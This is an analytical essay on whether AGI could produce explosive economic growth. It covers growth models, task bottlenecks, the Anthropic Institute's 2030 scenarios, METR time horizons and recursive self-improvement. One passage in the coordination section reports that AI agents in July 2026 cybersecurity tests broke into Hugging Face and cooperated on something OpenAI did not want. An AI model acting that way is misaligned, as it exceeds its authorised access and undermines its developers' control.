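Patel's best precedent is the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2% a year to 2%. Karpathy was suspicious of the early records but had no firm view. Another tenfold rise would take growth to 20%, and output would double in 3.8 years instead of 35. The first rise was slow, though. If the growth rate increases tenfold at a steady pace over a century, it doubles about every 30 years, so growth would rise from 2% to only 4% in the first 30 years. Patel could therefore be right about where growth ends up, even if Karpathy seemed right for the first few decades.

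AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied a general version of Christiano's test to history, looking for any period in which world output doubled in n years without having already doubled in 4n years or less. It found two such periods. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 BC to 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, apparently without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the criterion, so it counts as a slow takeoff by this test.

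The data are too poor to support much more than that. Most of them come from a single set of estimates made in 1998, and for prehistory such estimates are little better than informed guesses. AI Impacts had to extrapolate to rule out an earlier doubling before 10,000 BC. At the growth rate towards the end of that period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The page also has a note that the spreadsheet behind the check was "temporarily wrong". Even with perfect data, there would be only two great accelerations to compare, agriculture and industry, one on each side of the line.

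There are so few past cases that people can find support in them for almost any expectation. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are much more about the history of technology than about AI itself. One of its examples is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and went on to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. But an economist in 1700 who extrapolated the growth of the previous thousand years would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

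### Where AI differs from the dynamo

Factory owners needed new factories to get the full benefit of electricity, and a large part of the delay David described came from waiting for old machinery to wear out. Most firms that want to use AI already have the computers to do it, so they don't face that wait, although AI companies do have to build data centres.

Unlike the dynamo, AI might also do some of the reorganising. Second Thoughts suggests that it could adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to redesign jobs around them. But much of a company's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI system would have trouble learning how an old firm works. A start-up could avoid this problem by building its methods around AI from the beginning, and if it did well, its rivals would have to follow.

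Reliability is harder to speed up. Karpathy took a faultless ride in a self-driving Waymo car in about 2014, yet a decade later there were still only thousands of such cars. He calls the work in between a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%. If a job has ten steps and any mistake spoils the result, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 35% of jobs correctly. At 99% per step it completes 90% of them correctly, and at 99.9% it completes 99%.

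Law and competition can limit the effect of even a reliable system. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. Unlike Patel's immigrant, an AI system cannot hold a medical licence or answer for its mistakes in court, so a hospital still needs a doctor to take responsibility. In litigation, if AI lets both sides draft twice as many motions, lawyers may get more done while their clients gain little.

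These obstacles will probably keep the first years of AGI calmer than its abilities alone would suggest, but the calm may not last. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even AI that learns to improve itself cannot remove obstacles outside the technology, though they admit that such self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

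## What growth models say about output after automation

Electricity and computers still required people to work alongside them, so their history cannot show how an economy would grow once machines could do the work alone. Economists have tried to work this out with growth models, which calculate how output changes as an economy adds machines, workers and ideas. These models can produce either explosive growth or growth not far above today's, depending mainly on how much of the work AI takes over and how essential the remaining work is.

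### How automation could make growth explode

A standard model of output is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents match the shares of income that go to capital and labour, which Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put at 40% and 60% for the United States. If a country doubles its capital but not its workforce, output rises by only 32%. Doubling capital again costs twice as much and raises output by another 32%. Because of these diminishing returns, no country can grow fast for ever just by investing. Eventually most of its investment goes on replacing worn-out machines.

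AGI would change this by making labour something that people can build. If machines can do everything workers do, a country can spend part of its output on more machine workers as well as more factories. Doubling both K and L doubles output, so returns no longer diminish, and growth becomes

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

That alone would not make growth explosive. American capital is worth about 3.5 years of output and loses about 5% of its value a year, so investing 24.5% of output would give growth of 2% a year. For growth of 30% at the same rate of investment, each unit of capital would have to produce five times as much.

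AI workers might be productive enough for that. One that cost $20,000 in chips and did work worth $50,000 a year would pay for itself in about five months. Each extra AI worker would add less output than the last, until building factories for them earned the same return as building more of them. But with AI workers, better technology would permanently raise the growth rate, not just the level of output. If growth were already 30%, a 1% improvement in technology would add about 0.35 percentage points to growth in every later year. With steady technological progress, growth would keep accelerating.

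Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu based much of their case for explosive growth on this mechanism. They added that more AI workers would mean more researchers, whose discoveries would make every other worker more productive. They judged explosive growth plausible but thought nobody should be highly confident of it. Erdil also helped build GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI. In GATE, investment in computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power.

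In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) answer "Probably not", but they say that a textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers is enough to produce explosive growth.

In *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft, Tom Cunningham imagines 100 million AI workers, roughly one for each high-end chip likely to exist in 2030. Each is equivalent to a person, and their number doubles every year. He estimates that doubling the labour supply would raise output by a third each year, but this is too low. With his assumed labour share of two-thirds, output would rise by 59% even if capital stayed the same. As capital caught up, output would come close to doubling every year, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

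Nobody knows how many chips one AI worker would need. But if it took 100 chips, seven more years of doubling would make up the difference. So Cunningham's conclusion depends less on the starting number than on whether the doubling can continue and whether AI workers can replace people at everything.

### When the slowest tasks set the pace

If AI cannot do everything, the remaining work may limit economic growth. An architect who can design a house in a minute still has to wait for a planning officer and a bricklayer. This limit is stronger when the elasticity of substitution between different kinds of work, written σ, is lower.

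Suppose that two kinds of work each account for half of all costs, and that AI makes workers in one of them 100 times more productive. If y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of each kind of work done, relative to their starting levels, total output is

Y = (½ × y₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × y₂^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

As σ approaches 1, this formula becomes √(y₁ × y₂), and output rises tenfold. When σ is 0.5, it becomes 1/(½/y₁ + ½/y₂), and total output depends mostly on the scarcer kind of work. If workers cannot change jobs, y₁ is 100 and y₂ is still 1, so output only about doubles. If they can change jobs, the share of workers in the automated half falls from 50% to 9%. That half then produces 18 times as much as before, the other half produces 1.8 times as much, and total output rises 3.3-fold.

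| Elasticity | Can workers move? | Output (start = 1) | Growth per year over ten years | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes no difference | 10 | 25.9% | None |
| 0.5 | Yes | 3.3 | 12.7% | 4 |
| 0.5 | No | 2.0 | 7.1% | 2 |

The ceilings are the levels output would approach if AI made the automated half infinitely productive. If workers could move freely between the halves, they would all end up in the other half, which would produce twice as much as before, and total output would be four times its original level. Ordinary growth would add to these figures.

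Bottlenecks therefore do not rule out a decade of very fast growth. Even if workers could never change jobs, growth would run at more than three times its usual rate for ten years. But this requires the hundredfold improvement to arrive within the decade. If it took 30 years, it would add 4.1% a year if workers could change jobs freely and 2.3% if they could not.

Such growth also fades. When workers can move, the automated half's share of spending also falls to 9%, because its products become cheap. A second hundredfold improvement in the same tasks would raise output by only another 19%. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this effect to explain how automation could continue while growth stayed ordinary, if tasks are strong complements. As Cunningham notes, they also found that automating research step by step could make growth explode.

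Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti extend the bottleneck argument, calling the tasks that hold output back "weak links". According to Korinek and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti use evidence on how easily capital replaces labour to limit the plausible range of σ, and assume a value below 0.5. If σ were 0.25, output in the example would rise 2.4-fold with free movement, and could rise no more than 2.5-fold.

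The true value is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to a study of just three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates are above 1. All of these estimates come from periods when the price of one kind of work changed modestly relative to another, so they may not apply if that price falls by 99%.

The share of work that AI takes over matters even more. The table below gives the ceilings on output when σ is 0.5.

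| Share of work automated | Ceiling if workers cannot move | Ceiling if workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | None | None |

Much of the dispute between the two camps is about this table. Cunningham defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He says that if something still needs a person, AGI has not arrived, so bottlenecks are no objection to his argument. That follows from his definition, but most other definitions are less demanding. METR's covers only desk work, and an AI that met it would still leave nursing, building and much else to people. The occupations that Korinek and colleagues call cognitive employ about 62% of American workers. If AI did all of their work, the ceilings would be about 2.7 and 7. That would transform the economy, but output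 would not double every year indefinitely.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues published their model in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The model is built on the same weak links as co-author Charles Jones's earlier work, so it is not independent support for them. It covers only the United States up to 2030.

In the model, the effect of AI depends on how many tasks it can help with, how often people use it for them, and how much it lowers the cost of each. By the model's estimates, AI could help with 14% of the economy's work in mid-2026, and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. In the substantial scenario, AI can help with 30% of work by 2030 and people use it for 40% of that. AI then does or helps with 12% of all work, and lowers the cost of that work by about a third.

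AI can either help a worker with a task or take the task over. When it takes over, the money that would have paid wages for that task goes to the owners of capital, and displaced office workers need time to find other jobs. In the substantial scenario, AI takes over in 75% of cases, and one new human task appears for every four it automates. In the extreme scenario, it takes over in 90% of cases and no new human tasks appear.

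| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

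Few people would notice the modest scenario. In the substantial scenario, growth would exceed the 4.7% of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, while unemployment stayed low. The extreme scenario would be obvious because almost one in five cognitive workers would be out of work. Compared with a world without AI, pay would be 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 33.6% higher in other jobs. Growth would still be below the average of 19% a year needed to double output in four years, which Christiano's test requires of the world economy.

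The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the middle one is not their forecast. Peter McCrory, one of the authors, stressed in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios are "not predetermined". All three start from the same measurements and barely differ before the end of 2027. The authors conclude that nobody can yet rule out any of them. If they are right, the lack of disruption in 2026 statistics is almost no evidence about whether 2030 will be calm.

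The results also depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21% above its no-AI level if capital is hard to add and 43% above if capital is unlimited at today's returns. The average wage is 9% lower in the first case and 30% higher in the second. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and their gains can exceed the total savings from AI.

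The model probably understates the upper end of the range. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and faster research has little effect because research still depends on physical work and discoveries take decades to have their full effect. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas only 0.6% by 2030. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside reviewer thought this might underestimate how much AI could speed up technology. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and catastrophes, any of which could make the outcome worse.

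### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Predictions of double-digit economic growth are common in the AI industry. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30% or more. Moll and Imas think that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet money against an even higher rate. They consider 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline.

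One suggestion is that people first ask how much richer they expect to be in fifteen years. Many would consider twice as rich a lot, but that takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make the economy ten times as large in fifteen years and a hundred times as large in thirty. The question is a useful check on careless forecasts, but intuitions about income levels can also be wrong, since few people in 1800 would have believed how rich their descendants would become.

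Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things to be true at once:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively.

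The slow spread of earlier technologies is a good reason to doubt that automation will be fast. Cunningham replies that even a very long delay would not keep growth slow for long if potential output doubled every year. Suppose the economy closes only 3.4% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a rate that would take 20 years to halve a fixed gap. Output would still grow by 3% in the first year, 10% in the second, 21% in the third and 36% in the fourth. But this assumes that an economy can absorb more as the gap widens. If builders and electricians are already working at full capacity, they cannot install ten times as many machines just because that many would be useful.

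However, rapid growth may not require automating the whole economy. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth passes 15% with AI doing 30% of the work. In the worked example, automating half of all work produces growth of nearly 13% a year for a decade. Economy-wide automation matters more for keeping growth that high afterwards.

Spending could shift from whatever AI makes cheap to land and other scarce resources, or to what Imas calls relational goods, such as ballet performances, which people value partly because humans provide them. Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, doubted that people serving one another could make up a large part of the economy. Cunningham points out that people have been replacing tailors and live musicians with factory clothes and recordings for 200 years. He adds that a taste for human service would not stop the output of everything else from doubling.

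That is true of the goods themselves, but their effect on GDP growth also depends on their share of spending. That share can be small if their output grows fast enough. If everything else grew by 2% a year, automated goods whose output doubled every year would need only about 8% of spending to bring GDP growth to 10%. If their output grew by 30% a year, they would need about 29%.

If workers lose their incomes, there could be a shortage of buyers, but the wages that firms stop paying become income for somebody else. In the extreme scenario, labour's total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and capital's income is 81% higher. Demand would then fall short only if the owners of capital spent and invested too little of their gains. That could happen in a panic, and the Anthropic Institute's model cannot be used to rule it out, because it leaves out the possibility that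 job losses reduce spending and so cause further job losses. Such a shortfall would be more likely to interrupt growth for a few years than to prevent it for fifteen.

Cyber incidents would have to do increasing damage to keep growth down. To reduce growth from 15% to 10%, they would have to permanently destroy about 4% of output every year, on top of earlier losses. AI might also improve defences. A single serious attack could still have a large effect if governments responded by restricting AI, and the restrictions might last much longer than the damage.

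The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no help from faster research in the wider economy, so explosive technological progress does not seem necessary for growth that fast. But the scenario assumes that AI itself improves very quickly, which Anthropic says would probably require AI that improves itself.

Faster research would matter much more for keeping growth in double digits for decades. Cunningham argues that if AI raised the growth of the research workforce from 5% a year to 100%, productivity growth would also rise twentyfold. Korinek and colleagues start from similar theory but estimate a much smaller effect, because in their extreme scenario research spending is only about a third higher by 2030 than it would have been without AI. They do not consider a research workforce that doubles every year.

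Moll and Imas are therefore more convincing about sustained growth than about a single very fast year. Most of their conditions can partly fail without keeping growth below 10%. Fast automation is the hardest condition to do without, and slow automation alone could make them right about the next fifteen years.

### Why better AI may change little until it can coordinate

Growth models usually treat an AI worker as either able or unable to do a task. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an essay published by Google's DeepMind Institute on 29 October, offers a different explanation for the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects. It argues that tests of a single AI system don't measure what matters, because firms compete as organisations. It distinguishes competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (the ability to work well with others).

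The model behind the essay comes from Imas, Koh and Legg's *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). It includes an imaginary economy of coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score the reverse. A firm needs both skills, and its competence is 1/(½/c + ½/w), where c and w are its workers' average coding and writing scores. The example with an elasticity of 0.5 uses the same formula. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5.

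Suppose an AI system scores 3 at both. It would easily beat any of these people working alone, but a hundred copies would still have a competence of 3 because they all have the same weaknesses, so the human firm would remain more competent. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese report on the work, describes a test of 100 people in six subjects that supports the idea. Performance in one subject barely predicted performance in another, and pairs with complementary strengths outperformed random pairs by 32%.

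Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. In the model, adding workers first raises output per person, because they can specialise, and later lowers it, because they spend more time keeping one another informed. If the workers' average coordination score is q, the best size for a firm is

best size = 1.75/(1 − q) − 1

At a coordination score of 0.75, which the coders and writers have, the best firm size is 6 workers, rising to about 17 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. At 1 there is no limit to the best size, and one firm can produce more per worker than any smaller rival. Steady improvement in coordination would so have modest effects for a long time and then an enormous one. If AI reached that point, whole firms of AI agents could suddenly drive human firms out of business, whereas AI that improved only at tasks would gradually replace people inside existing firms.

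Imas and colleagues say that their formula is somewhat "ad hoc" and that the scenarios are not forecasts. They cite evidence that AI agents still coordinate badly. In studies from 2025, teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%, though these results are already old by AI standards. They also mention the cybersecurity tests of July 2026, which involved roughly 1,200 agents, as an example of what can go wrong when many agents interact. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face during those tests worked together effectively on something OpenAI did not want them to do.

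AI may also need less coordination than people do. People form teams partly because no one person has the time or knowledge to do everything. If one AI system could carry out a whole project, more competent AI could change the economy without any breakthrough in teamwork. The model allows for part of this, since firms can shrink as a manager with AI agents does what used to take a department. This change would be gradual and might hardly show in employment figures.

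In a post about the essay, Imas wrote that AI's effects would probably appear in wages before employment or market structure. In the model, skilled people earn far more than they could outside these firms because they are scarce. A specialist earns about 4.15, compared with 0.25 for staying out of production. Firms can copy an AI system at the cost of running it, which ends the scarcity and lowers pay. According to 新智元, specialists' pay in the model drops by 30% once AI matches the average person, even with no layoffs. A specialist would then earn about 2.9, still far more than 0.25, so nobody would have a reason to leave.

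In practice, wages are less flexible than this. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, if pay adjusts immediately, cognitive wages fall to 42% below their no-AI level, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If pay adjusts very slowly, wages end up 2.8% higher than without AI, and unemployment among these workers reaches 24%. Employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff, but pay for new hires follows productivity closely. If Imas is right about the order of events, the earliest sign would probably be lower starting salaries in jobs that AI can do, while total employment and average pay still looked normal.

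## How fast capabilities are growing, and whether AI speeds its own progress

Every growth model of AI needs an assumption about how quickly the AI itself improves. Tests of successive AI models show how fast they have improved so far. In 2026, the companies that build them also began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. A model with a five-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours, so the horizon doesn't measure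 how long the model can work before it fails.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

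METR's tasks show how quickly a hard test can become too easy for the newest models. When METR published the measure in March 2025, the leading model had a horizon of about an hour. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes (METR 2026), but even the larger set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, estimating the times for the rest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

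The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

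### Three growth rates from one set of results

METR's January figures give three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend line starts. The last column shows the result of applying each to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth over one year | Growth over two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 13 times | 70 hours |
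| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 48 times | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 302 times | 1,611 hours |

In 40-hour working weeks, the three forecasts are just under two weeks, about six weeks and about 40 weeks. AI that could do 40 weeks of software work from one instruction could take on whole programming projects. If the limit were two weeks, people would still do the long projects.

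Starting the trend line later leaves out the slower early years, which shortens the estimated doubling time. The shortest estimate is the best guide to the next two years if progress really sped up in 2024, but the longest may be best if that year began a temporary burst. Few models have led the field since 2024, so the shortest estimate depends on a handful of results. One plausible cause of a real change is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Newsroom America credits it with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but developers find it harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear. A trend that depends on it might not extend to management or scientific judgment.

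The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023 it was 165 days on METR's old tasks and 131 on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised them for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend line steeper.

### Combining many tests into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more than software. It puts many tests on one scale by statistically estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. If enough models have taken several of the tests, an old model that took only easy ones can be compared with a new model that took only hard ones. The index keeps working after a test reaches its ceiling, as long as people keep writing harder ones. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this method "benchmark stitching" and consider it a sound basis for extrapolation.

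The index has no natural unit, so people often translate it into time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the usual rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, share the top of the ECI, according to the blogger Zvi. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 65 on a rival index from Artificial Analysis, ahead of Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 61. On FrontierSWE v2, a hard programming test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and its predecessor 56.3%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

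Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What a success rate of 50% is worth

A model with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable at much shorter tasks, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives each model's 80% horizon. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, at four hours. If k is 1 in METR's formula, that implies a 50% horizon of 16 hours but a 99% horizon of under ten minutes.

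How much an unreliable model helps depends on how hard its work is to check. Suppose an engineer has an eight-hour task that AI gets right half the time. If she can check the result in an hour and redoes the task herself when it is wrong, she spends five hours on average. If checking takes five hours, she spends nine on average, which is longer than doing the task without AI. If a program can test the answer instead, the AI can keep trying until an answer passes. Many tasks in AI benchmarks can be tested this way.

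Naam argues that the famous charts therefore badly overstate what AI can do at work. He uses figures released by OpenAI and Google on AI agents in their own research. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Time horizons that forecasters infer from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. One reason is that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap.

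A constant gap would only push back the forecast dates. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 15 months at METR's fastest rate and 33 months at its slowest. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's other figures look more impressive. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents were completing 46% of such tasks without human help by October 2026, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

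These figures can be reconciled with Naam's. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of the two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That means the horizon doubled roughly every five months, well within the range of METR's trends. But the same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. This is a crude calculation from two points, and it extrapolates to tasks much shorter than either range. Still, it suggests that agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but remained almost as unreliable at short ones. The gain on long tasks will matter less to people who want to leave AI unsupervised, and so need it to be reliable, than to people who want it to produce an occasional breakthrough.

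Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. OpenAI said the agents still struggled with research judgment and planning experiments.

### When AI research feeds on itself

If better software halves the computation that each of a company's AI researchers needs, the company can run twice as many on the same chips, and they should find the next improvement sooner. But the next improvement is usually harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that developers have already taken some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

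Whether progress accelerates depends on which of these two effects is stronger. Economists usually write the speed of progress as

improvement in A per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is the efficiency of AI software and R is research effort. The constant δ sets the overall pace, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

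The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and researchers never duplicate work, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | Runs away within 41 months |
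| 1.07 | 12, 11.5, 11, 10.5, 10 | Runs away after about 23 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | Fades |

If AI does all the research, a 16-fold rise in efficiency takes about two and a half years when r is 2 and 15 years when r is 0.5. Full automation is therefore not enough on its own to produce an explosion.

The equation gives infinite efficiency after 41 months, which nobody expects to happen. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this result requires the time between AI generations to shrink towards zero. If each generation doubled efficiency but took at least three months to train and test, progress in the top row of the table would settle at one doubling every three months, which is still a 16-fold improvement every year. Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity on any particular date.

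### Estimates of the return to research

Tom Davidson and co-authors use the equation above in a 2026 paper on when automated AI research would produce explosive growth. Ord explains that in their model, AI can already do research and development as well as a person, and then becomes more efficient. He calls this a "labour explosion" because it produces more AI workers rather than cleverer ones, so the model may understate what could happen. Tadepalli adds that the paper treats AI as one sector of an economy in which progress in each sector spreads to others. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself inside a software company might then keep going with outside help, such as better chips.

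Tadepalli himself starts his analysis before full automation. He separates AI's efficiency from its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If AI can do only half of them, human researchers move to the other half and become the bottleneck, much as the slowest tasks hold back a whole economy. With his elasticity of substitution of 0.61, research in that case could go at most 5.9 times as fast as people working alone, however efficient the AI became. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be 366 times.

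An explosion therefore requires the returns for efficiency and capability to both be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the capability return from METR's time horizons at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52, which includes the top and bottom rows of the table. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion.

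That 49% is best read as reflecting uncertainty, mainly about how quickly software becomes more efficient. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of this growth differ by a factor of ten. Genewein and colleagues cite threefold growth a year for image recognition and sixfold growth a year in a broader recent study. If research effort had grown 2.8-fold in the same year, threefold efficiency growth would give a return of 1.07, as in Tadepalli's central case. Sixfold growth would give 1.74, and a doubling only 0.67.

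His model also leaves out two other uses of chips, training new models and running experiments. Suppose research output is the square root of the product of thinking and experiments, and better software speeds up only the thinking. Doubling efficiency would then raise research output by 41%, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. The true threshold is probably lower, because efficient software also lets many experiments run on less compute, but an r of 1.07 would exceed it only if the bottleneck were small.

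In September 2026 Tom Cunningham and co-authors estimated that these loops were not yet self-sustaining. Tadepalli says their method needs fewer assumptions than his but makes less use of past data. The two results are compatible, because he asks what would happen if recent rates of improvement continued, and AI may still be doing too little of the research today for the loop to sustain itself.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

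Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's research that Claude leads, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that this share rose from almost nothing in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

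METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Zvi quotes the assessment's main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

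METR's best guess, according to Rodriguez, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the missing details could show rivals how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it hard to say by how much.

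Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even so, overall progress could be only about twice as fast. If half of the work went 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole would go 1.85 times as fast. The estimate also comes from informal polls, and in May METR (2026) had judged an earlier staff survey at Anthropic to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

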